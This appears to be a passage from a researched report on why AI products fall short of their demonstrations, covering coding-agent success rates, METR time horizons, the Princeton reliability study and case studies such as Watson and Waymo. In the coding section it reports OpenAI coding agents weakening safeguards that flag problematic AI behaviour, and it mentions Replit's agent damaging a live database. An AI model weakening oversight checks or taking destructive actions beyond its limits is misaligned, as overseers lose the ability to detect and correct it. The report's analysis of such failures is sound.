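If people wrote 10% of that code, each engineer would still be writing 4.5 times the whole 2024 average by hand, which is hard to believe. Either Claude's share is well above 90% by volume, or the two figures count different things. Neither figure measures how often Claude's attempts succeed, because code counts as written by Claude even if an engineer rejected three attempts before accepting the fourth.

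A narrower measure gives a much lower figure. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings used in that estimate.

Anthropic is also an unusual customer, because it makes the product and its employees know it well. Early in 2026, Anthropic's coding agent wrote about 4% of the changes recorded on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That is heavy use for a single product less than two years after Devin's launch, but it is far below 90%.

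OpenAI has published something closer to a reliability figure for its own researchers' agents. The table shows the estimated share of tasks that the agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Research task | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | March 2026 | 23% |
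| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August to October 2026 | 25% |

Success at least doubled in seven months, although OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do. The difference between the last two rows is just as important. An agent that watches a training run only has to notice that something is wrong, and after a false alarm someone only has to take a quick look. Code that serves a model has to work with everything around it and probably has to be fast. A researcher who knew only the average would trust the agent too much to write serving code and too little to monitor training runs.

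Over an earlier six-month period, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

### Why engineers use an agent that fails half the time

An agent that fails at more than half of its longer tasks would be useless as a driver, but it can still save time in programming because an engineer can check the result and discard it if it is wrong.

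Suppose a task takes t hours by hand, the agent succeeds with probability p, and reviewing its work takes r hours. If the engineer always spots a failure and then does the task by hand, the expected time with the agent is

r + (1 − p)t

This is less than t whenever r is less than pt. For a three-hour task, an agent with Devin's 15% success rate at Answer.AI saves time only if the review takes less than 27 minutes. At a 46% success rate, the review can take up to 83 minutes, so an agent can be worth using with less than one nine (90%) of reliability.

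The formula leaves out the agent's price. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, which would be a significant expense for most companies. The formula also assumes that people give up on bad work promptly, but one team member at Answer.AI spent hours on a 90-minute feature.

Automated tests reduce r because they reject many failures before anyone has to read them. They also help the agent. When Cognition gave Devin the final tests along with the problem, it solved 23 of 100 problems, compared with 13.86% without them. Part of that gain was artificial, because some tests required an exact error message that nobody could have guessed, and the difference is only just larger than chance would explain with samples this size. But a programmer can often write a test before asking for the code, and an agent can run it repeatedly. Oncologists had no test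 that would show within minutes whether Watson had chosen the right drug.

Mistakes in code are also usually reversible until the company releases it. Developers work on copies and keep every earlier version, so a bad change that a reviewer rejects only wastes time. Replit's agent was so destructive because it had access to the live database, which lacked this protection.

Integration was also easier than in a hospital or a shop. Code is text, and programmers already control their tools by typing commands, so an agent can use much the same tools as they do. Nobody had to install cameras or persuade thousands of merchants to supply their stock levels. Devin still failed repeatedly with nbdev, a development tool that Answer.AI relied on, even after the team gave it the documentation.

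Developers could also decide for themselves whether to use an agent. Liquid AI subscribed to Devin on the first day of general sale, and the company's developer had finished ten tests before the end of the month. A hospital can spend longer than that approving a contract. A developer who is disappointed by an agent can easily cancel the subscription and try again when a better model comes out.

All of these advantages already existed in March 2024, and Devin still failed at most tasks, so they can't explain the change by themselves. The models had to get much better first. The advantages probably explain why heavy use followed within months of the models improving, while many hospitals still hadn't installed a better sepsis model three years after its release.

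### When nobody reads the code

This arrangement depends on people reviewing the work, and there is now far more of it to review. If an engineer in 2024 spent half an hour a day reading a colleague's code, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take more than 22 hours a day. So Anthropic's engineers can't be checking all of it the way they used to. They may read only the risky parts, or rely on tests and other agents.

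In November 2026 OpenAI described a "Performance Factory" of agents that find and fix whatever is slowing ChatGPT down, with a step called adversarial review to strengthen the diagnosis. According to The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline at Anthropic, and an engineer then decided whether to deploy the fix. Approving a fix that has passed its tests is a much lighter check than reading every line. Product managers and sales staff at OpenAI now also submit code that runs on internal systems, according to the technology publication Every, and they are presumably less able to judge it than an engineer would be.

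An automated reviewer can be very good and still miss the errors that matter if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose 20% of changes are faulty. If the reviewer catches nine in ten of the faulty changes, 2% of all changes are faulty and get through. If it shares the coding agent's blind spots on half of the faulty changes and catches nine in ten of the rest, 11% of all changes are faulty and get through. Using a different model for the review should help, but only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

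METR's study gives some idea of what tests alone would let through. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Newer agents would surely do better. But many of those rejections were for poor code quality, which a company can ignore for months because untidy code still runs. It causes problems later, when people or agents have to change it.

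More code also means more faults at the same error rate. If the share of faulty code that gets past review stayed constant, an engineer contributing 45 times as much code would release 45 times as many faults. Keeping the number of faults unchanged would require between one and two extra nines of reliability, at a time when people are reading less of the code.

Some faults can also weaken the checks. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. An ordinary bug may crash a program or fail a test, which prompts someone to look for it, whereas a weakened safeguard produces fewer alerts, just as having fewer problems would.

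## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Coding agents closed much of the gap between demonstration and use within about two years. Self-driving cars took far longer to do so, and Watson for Oncology never did. The table compares the cases by cause. Most of the products had several problems, so the fourth column is a judgement about which mattered most.

| Case | What was shown | What use required | Main cause of the gap | Outcome |
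|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD Anderson's adviser | Pilot accuracy near 90% on lung cancer | Working with the hospital's current records | Integration cost and shifting goals | Never used to treat patients |
| Watson for Oncology | A quiz win, then agreement with doctors | Advice that helps patients under local rules | Agreement measured instead of benefit | Given up by IBM |
| Waymo | Trouble-free rides | Extremely rare serious crashes | Tail cases | Public service in 14 cities, years late |
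| Tesla | Film of one mapped route | Driving on unfamiliar routes | Selected route and run | Small driverless service from 2026 |
| Uber and Argo AI | Test cars with safety drivers | A driverless service that pays | Cost of a long wait | Sold; closed |
| Cruise | Driverless rides in San Francisco | Safe handling of odd crashes, and regulators' trust | One accident and how Cruise reported it | GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
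| Google's eye software | High accuracy on readable photographs | A reading for every patient | Unreadable photographs | In wide use in India, slower in Thailand |
| Epic Sepsis Model | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's tests | Early warnings at other hospitals | Different patients and a flattering measure | Better version in 2022 |
| Duplex | Two chosen phone calls | Calls to any restaurant | Selection, with people behind many calls | Kept for narrow tasks |
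| Just Walk Out | Shops without tills | A correct bill for a full trolley | Far more human reviews than planned | Left Amazon's supermarkets, kept in small shops |
| Presto | "Non-intervention" above 95% | Orders taken without people | Hidden human help | Regulator's order; share trading suspended |
| McDonald's and IBM | Trial in over 100 restaurants | Correct orders at an acceptable cost | Unknown | Ended in 2024; new system due from 2027 |
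| New Siri | A few chosen requests | Right answers from anyone's messages and apps | Unreliable software | Released after 27 months |
| Instant Checkout | A purchase inside ChatGPT | Tax, stock and payments for many merchants | Integration cost and weak demand | Withdrawn within six months |
| Klarna | Two-thirds of chats handled | Good service on difficult chats too | Too much weight on cost | Recruited people again, kept the assistant |
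| Commonwealth Bank | 2,000 fewer calls a week, by its own count | Less work for staff | Misjudged staffing needs | 45 jobs kept |
| Replit's agent and Operator | Tasks done from plain instructions | Obeying limits every time | Limits that relied on the model itself | Safeguards changed |
| Devin | A freelance job, partly done | Finishing ordinary programming tasks | Weak models | Much improved by 2026 |

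### Choosing what to show and what to measure

A presenter can choose the task, the inputs and which attempt to show. Apple's 2024 presentation of Siri remains controversial for this reason. 9to5Mac quotes a critic who complained that Apple hadn't demonstrated the features live, even with its own staff following a script, and called the presentation a concept video. Federighi denied this, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'* (2025). Even if he is right, Apple picked the requests, so viewers couldn't ask about a different flight or try emails that left out the flight number.

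A presenter who has only one live attempt at a demonstration can't pick the best of several takes, but can still choose inputs the product handles well unless someone else supplies them.

Companies also tend to measure what they can count early. IBM counted how often its system agreed with doctors, and Presto counted how often restaurant staff had to step in. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on a similar problem with the American bar exam. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of candidates, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and tests practical skills much less. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the problem is general, because the tasks that are easiest to turn into a benchmark tend to be the least like professional work.

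In medicine, AI products are often not tested on the measure that matters, which is whether patients do better. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* blames the route by which most such devices reach the American market. Under that route, a maker must show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not that it improves patient outcomes.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that optimising for benchmarks makes the gap predictable, because a developer's tests may then hide weaknesses that customers will find. If this effect were strong, the gap would probably widen as scores rise. There is little evidence that it does, and METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found no clear widening among the best models of each period. Benchmarks can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Separating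 signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests for one particular fix, and such tests can reject other correct solutions.

### Different inputs and rare ones

Medical imaging has some of the best data on how models perform when their inputs change, because researchers often test a model again on images from another hospital. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average with outside data. Individual results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall. Kelly and colleagues suspect that journals publish too few disappointing results, so the true average fall may be larger.

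For a buyer, the spread in results is more worrying than the average. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* found an average sensitivity of 0.92 in studies that tested models only on their own data and 0.90 in studies that used outside data. But a further outside test would be expected to fall anywhere from 0.32 to 0.99. A hospital that installed such a model might catch about a third of its lupus patients or nearly all of them, and it could not tell which from the average.

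Some changes in conditions affect accuracy much more than others. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model that kept its accuracy at a hospital in Jammu, India, after training on a different collection of scans. Another model fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when researchers tested it on languages they had left out of its training. Conditions can also change after a good test. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats evidence of reliability as valid only while the operating conditions stay materially the same. A change in South Korea's insurance rules made Watson's earlier agreement rates out of date.

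A few hundred local inputs will usually reveal a large change of this kind. Tail cases are much harder to find. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation on the roads, and each arises once in a million trips. About one trip in a hundred then includes one of them, so a demonstration of 20 trips has an 82% chance of including none. A test of 1,000 trips would include about ten. If engineers fixed those ten one by one, 99.9% of the kinds would remain unfixed.

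Progress therefore depends on fixes that also work in situations nobody has seen yet. A drive-through has an easier version of the problem, because customers can change a menu item in only a limited number of ways. An employee can also take the order when a customer asks for a change the system can't handle.

### Hidden costs and hidden people

The cost of each connection a product needs has to be recovered through sales. If connecting a merchant costs $5,000 and each sale brings in $2 of extra profit, the merchant needs 2,500 sales to break even, however good the model is. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* mentions baskets with several items and loyalty schemes among the reported difficulties, neither of which comes up when a presenter buys one item.

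Modest projects can avoid much of this cost. While MD Anderson was working on its cancer adviser, its IT group was trying out AI that recommended hotels to patients' families and identified patients who needed help with their bills. Davenport and Ronanki, in *Artificial Intelligence for the Real World*, describe the results as much more promising than the cancer adviser's. The comparison doesn't show that integration was the reason, though, because recommending a hotel is also easier than recommending chemotherapy, and mistakes do less harm.

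Human help can be a sensible way to run a service, but it distorts the evidence because observers credit the software with work that people did. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey and interviews with people who build agents, found that teams deliberately limit what their agents may do alone. *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls human review after launch a costly substitute for better tests beforehand. Forecasters go wrong when they assume that the people will soon be unnecessary and nobody has measured how often they step in.

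### Who benefits from a favourable reading

Founders need investors and staff, investors want their shares to rise, and a manager who has signed a large contract would rather not find out that it was a mistake. Reporters get a better story from a machine that beats doctors than from one that agrees with them. Vuori (2023), writing for the business school INSEAD, recalls that senior managers and the media claimed Watson would soon surpass the sharpest doctors.

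The incentives can reverse later. Once a product is in trouble, its failure makes a better story, and some critics exaggerated when they described Amazon's reviewers as cashiers watching from India. Companies also sometimes need to lower expectations. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes self-driving companies scaling back their claims to reset what the public and their funders expected.

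Sincere enthusiasm can lead to the same mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan adds that this doesn't seem to be because there is any identifiable task that radiologists still do better than AI. Hinton may therefore have been roughly right about AI's capability even though he was wrong about jobs.

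Incentives alone can't create a gap between what people expect from a demonstration and how the product performs, because the demonstration wouldn't mislead anyone if the product worked as well in use as it did on stage. Incentives mostly delay the point at which somebody checks.

### Coverage and accuracy in one sum

Several of these mechanisms fit into a single identity. Divide everything that customers bring to a product into types. Let w₁ be the share of inputs that belong to the first type and s₁ the success rate on it, and so on for all n types. Then

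delivered success = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The shares add up to 1, and the success rate s is zero for any type the product doesn't serve. A presenter who selects inputs shows only types with a high s. New surroundings change the shares, the success rates or both. Tail cases are many types with tiny shares, and a missing connection sets s to zero. Human help raises the success rate that customers see, so measuring the software alone means counting inputs that people rescued as failures.

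A hypothetical assistant books repair visits for a company with many branches. Its maker demonstrates it on ordinary bookings, which succeed 95% of the time.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Success rate | Delivered success | Loss compared with 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary booking | 60% | 95% | 57 points | 0 points |
| Booking with a complication, such as two faults | 20% | 60% | 12 points | 7 points |
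| Rare request | 5% | 20% | 1 point | 3.75 points |
| Request for a branch with no connected calendar | 15% | 0% | 0 points | 14.25 points |
| All requests | 100% | | 70 points | 25 points |

The unconnected branches cause 57% of the loss. Connecting half of them would add about six percentage points, if their customers make the same mix of requests as everyone else. A better model that raised success on ordinary bookings from 95% to 99% would add only 2.4 points. The maker could accurately report an 82% success rate on requests the assistant could accept, but that figure would leave out the unconnected branches, which are the biggest problem. With other numbers, the complicated bookings could easily matter more, so a company has to measure how much of its own loss each problem causes before deciding what to fix.

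The sum treats a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad, but a wrong answer can be worse. A patient whose eye photograph is unreadable still gets sent to a specialist, while a patient with a missed diagnosis goes home.

Health researchers use a similar calculation for drugs. In *Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management*, Galactionova, Tediosi and colleagues (2015) start with the share of malaria patients who seek care. For each type of provider and drug, they work out how many of these patients get the drug, take all of it and recover, and then they add up the results. They cite an earlier evaluation in which the standard treatment worked 98% of the time in theory and about 38% in practice. Their own estimates for 43 African countries ran from 8% to 72%, although most countries recommended similar drugs.

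Performance fell even further from about 95% in a study of real AI systems. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models, all now old, on ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. The study then tested 1,298 members of the public, some of whom used the same models for help. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, but the participants who used them named one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time.

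About 26 points were therefore lost before the model made a useful suggestion, and at least 34 more afterwards. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that lacked important information. Only 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, so people also had to pick the right one from a list of mostly wrong ones. Participants who used a search engine or their own knowledge did better than those who used a chatbot. Neither exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these results well.

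### Whether demonstrations mislead systematically

Demonstrations mislead systematically if products usually do worse in use than their demonstrations led people to expect. A collection of retreats can't establish this, and it can even suggest the opposite of the truth.

Studying only the products that ended in retreat can make a convincing demonstration look like a warning sign, even when products that had one were less likely to retreat. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 products, 900 have a convincing demonstration and 100 don't, and 200 of the first group and 60 of the second end in retreat. The risk of retreat is 22% with a convincing demonstration and 60% without one, yet 77% of the 260 retreats began with a convincing demonstration because far more products had one.

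Some well-known products met or beat expectations. In 2020 AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a contest whose organisers chose proteins with unpublished structures, so its makers couldn't select the inputs. The contest also measured something biologists wanted to know. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which researchers worldwide now use. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview and promised very little. Anyone could try it on their own questions that day, so the public demonstration was already a deployment, and users could ignore most of its mistakes without much harm.

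Machine translation could go on either list, depending on when it is judged. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a program translating a few dozen chosen Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and enthusiasts expected a general solution within several years. A study of the next ten years would have recorded a failure, and a critical report in 1966 led the American government to cut most of its funding for machine translation. Half a century later, free translation services had hundreds of millions of users, many of whom needed only the rough meaning of a page.

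Medical imaging offers better evidence that test results usually overstate a system's performance. A review cited in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* found that 80% of algorithms did worse on outside data, 24% of them by more than 10%. This supports calling the error systematic in its direction, though only in one field. It also suggests that most of the declines were modest. Because the review compares two tests, it provides little evidence about performance in daily use.

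The closest thing to a complete sample of retreats also comes from medicine. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined all 903 AI devices that the American regulator had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. The rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that an otherwise typical device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without such a study and a 3.7% risk with one, but these estimates are so uncertain that the true risks could be equal.

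The 95% of devices that weren't recalled may not all have succeeded. A maker has little reason to recall a device that hospitals bought and stopped using, and many of the devices were too new to have had much time to fail. But the recall rate is still far more informative than a list of famous recalls, because it also counts the devices that weren't recalled.

A fair study of demonstrations would have to choose its products before anyone knew how they turned out. Researchers could take every AI product that companies showed at a set of events in one year and record what each company promised, for whom and by when. They would then check every product on fixed dates, including those that quietly disappeared, and measure success the same way for each. They would also need products launched without a demonstration for comparison. If about 30% ended in retreat, a sample of around 80 would estimate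 that rate to within ten percentage points.

### Reliability and the rival explanations

One way to weigh the causes of a retreat is to ask what the company would have done if the software had made no mistakes. Apple's executives blamed the Siri delay on reliability, according to Benzinga's *Apple executives say reliability took priority over deadline amid Siri delay*, so the company would almost certainly have released the new Siri on time. Regulation can explain at most the further wait in Europe and China.

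Poor reliability is also the best-supported cause in the cases of Presto and Devin. Presto's first version needed a person for every order, and Devin's early customers counted its failures. Independent researchers measured the errors of Epic's first sepsis model, and a better model then reduced them. Self-driving companies missed their dates mainly because they couldn't safely remove the drivers. The incidents with Replit's agent and Operator were also reliability failures, though each led to new safeguards rather than a withdrawal.

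Unreliability may not have ended every self-driving program. For Uber and Argo, the evidence is at least as strong that the cost of waiting was the cause. A single accident rarely explains a retreat by itself, since Uber kept its division for almost three years after its fatal crash and Waymo has survived several recalls. Cruise's accident did unusual damage because it also led regulators to lose trust in the company.

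OpenAI would probably have had to change Instant Checkout even with a perfect model. Walmart's shoppers were three times less likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT than when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The comparison is rough because only some products were for sale in the chat. Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) quotes a Walmart executive who said that customers were afraid of receiving five boxes if each item had its own checkout, a fear that better answers from the model wouldn't have removed.

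However, people do seem willing to shop with AI. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports a fifteenfold rise in AI shopping orders on Shopify, probably from a very low base. It also describes tests in which checkouts, product data and refunds still weren't ready for agents. The evidence therefore points more to unfinished integration and weak demand for OpenAI's checkout than to a general dislike of buying through AI.

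The best-supported cause of Watson for Oncology's retreat is that IBM never showed that it helped patients. Even if the software had copied New York doctors' preferences perfectly, it would still have recommended drugs that Chinese doctors couldn't prescribe. Its dangerous recommendations were failures of reliability, but their frequency is unknown. At MD Anderson, the change of records system and the shifting goals are much better documented than any inaccuracy. Google's eye software was accurate when it gave a reading, so its trouble in Thailand came mostly from cases where it gave none.

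Amazon said it removed Just Walk Out because shoppers wanted to see what they were spending. That may itself be a reliability problem, since a system that needs people to check the basket afterwards can't show a dependable total while the customer is still shopping.

The public accounts of Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and the McDonald's trial with IBM give no error rates, so they don't allow a firm verdict.

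People who build agents most often name reliability as their main concern. In the *Measuring Agents in Production* survey, 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also states that even leading agents are unreliable enough to hamper deployment in many settings. But the survey asked developers about development, so it could easily miss products that worked but that customers didn't want.

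## How reliable agents are when reliability is measured directly

Researchers can measure an agent's reliability by giving it the same task several times and then changing one condition at a time. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones, but only slightly more reliable overall.

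### How the Princeton study worked

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 tasks require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. The airline tasks of *τ-bench* involve changing bookings and paying refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including mistakes in the answer key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

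Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and command names. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount. The table lists the twelve metrics.

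| Dimension | Metrics | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost | Low, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when formats change, and when the wording changes | Near the maximum for the first two; wording still matters |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which reflects both | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on *τ-bench* only |
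| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule; severity of violations | Fewer violations, and few severe ones |

### How the consistency score works

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on one task. Its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

At p = 0.5 the score is 0, the lowest possible, because a user cannot predict whether the next run will succeed. At p = 0.8 it is 0.6², or 0.36, and at p = 1 it is 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its users know what to expect. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

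This measure distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36, while one that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 1.

Testing an agent with five runs per task makes it look somewhat more consistent than it is. If its true success rate on a task is 50%, it will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck, and its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0. At a true rate of 80%, the expected score is 0.49 instead of 0.36. The scores were low even with this upward bias. Outcomes also varied even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever the model allowed it.

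The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Their costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA, so a company could have trouble setting a budget even for a task an agent always completes.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a weak model that fails the same hard task five times is scored as perfectly consistent on it.

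### Progress on confidence and safety, less on wording

The agents coped surprisingly well with broken tools, but much less well with small changes of wording. A customer's request to "end my plan" means the same as "cancel my subscription", but rewording of this kind could turn a success into a failure. The newest models were only modestly better at handling rewording. The agents may be less robust to faults than these results suggest, because the injected faults cover only some of the changes that happen in real systems.

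Calibration improved much more. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, because an agent that is right on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but equally confident in its correct answers and its mistakes. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. On GAIA, discrimination had not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse. Any plan to have people review only the doubtful cases depends on discrimination.

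The most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

The overall score is also easy to misread because it gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness is itself an average of three metrics. If an agent's score for reworded requests rose from 0.8 to 1, its overall score would rise by only about 0.02. The other two robustness scores were already near their maximum, so the way the overall score is calculated explains part of its flat trend. But consistency improved little even though it had plenty of room to improve.

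The researchers acknowledge that other ways of averaging are possible. They also tested only two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps), and a different scaffold might have given different results. There were 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

Errors in the benchmark can also make an agent look unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set of airline tasks with results on a checked set that excluded the faulty tasks. Almost every agent scored better for predictability and safety on the checked set. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. However, removing the faulty tasks didn't reliably raise consistency, so marking errors probably don't explain the low consistency scores.

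### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that succeeded every time, however users worded their requests and whatever its tools did, would need no separate reliability score. The problem might therefore disappear as models improve, and the consistency formula partly supports this. An agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², so 99% accuracy guarantees a score of at least 0.96.

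Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability and reliability are independent, so a more capable model isn't automatically more reliable. Their results fit this view fairly well, since larger models weren't generally more consistent and some newer ones were worse at telling their successes from their failures.

The objection holds for outcome consistency when accuracy is near 100%, but it weakens as accuracy falls. At 80% accuracy, the guaranteed minimum consistency is only 0.36. High accuracy also doesn't limit how much harm a failure can do, because an agent that is 99% accurate could still delete a database in the other 1% of runs. And an agent that scores 99% on a fixed test has shown that accuracy only for the wordings and tools in the test.

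### METR's horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons give another view of reliability, because METR publishes them at two success rates. It runs each model several times on a set of tasks and fits a curve that relates success to the time a skilled human would need. If a task takes t hours and the model's 50% horizon is h hours, then

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. It reaches 80% when (t/h)^β is 1/4, so

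80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With β = 0.6, it is about a tenth.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column divides the first horizon by the second.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (95% range) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes (21 to 105) | 6.0 |
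| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes (32 to 132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes (27 to 170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes (52 to 159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes (24 to 109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) | 5.6 |

The file has no figures for newer leading models, though Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The April model's 80% horizon was about three hours, compared with 49 minutes five months earlier, but an agent still fails one in five tasks at its 80% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% figure; measuring one would require many more tasks.

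The same page describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, which would keep the ratio roughly constant. Five of the six models in the table are close to the range of four to six that METR found in 2025. Opus 4.6 is the exception, probably largely because of the shape of its curve. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon.

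The note also compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best one used the same slope for every model, which makes the ratio the same for every model too. So there is little evidence that the ratio really differs between models or shrinks as they improve.

The 80% horizon is also not a fully separate measurement. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explained that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. A model that improves at very hard tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon.

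Critics and METR disagree about whether the published time horizons are too short or too long. The March note found that other reasonable curves would raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis using a different statistical model, argues that the published figures are about ten times too long. Buyers should treat the figures as very rough estimates of how long a task an agent can do with 80% success.

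### Why long tasks are hard to measure

One reason for the wide ranges is a shortage of long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours on that set is unreliable. A few tasks can change the result a lot. Most of METR's tasks are private, and when it left out the public ones, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to just over seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks.

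Measuring how long such tasks take people is also expensive. When METR expanded the set in January, it had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). By its own analysis, four-fifths of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, because overestimating a task makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This would inflate the best models' 50% horizons.

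These errors affect the level of the time horizons more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

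Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises as tasks lengthen from two minutes to 30. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The 80% horizons in the table are all longer than 30 minutes, so their next tenfold rise will probably take a larger improvement than the last one did.

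Among tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, its outcome consistency on these tasks would be at least 0.67, so a user's main difficulty would be knowing which third a new task belonged to.

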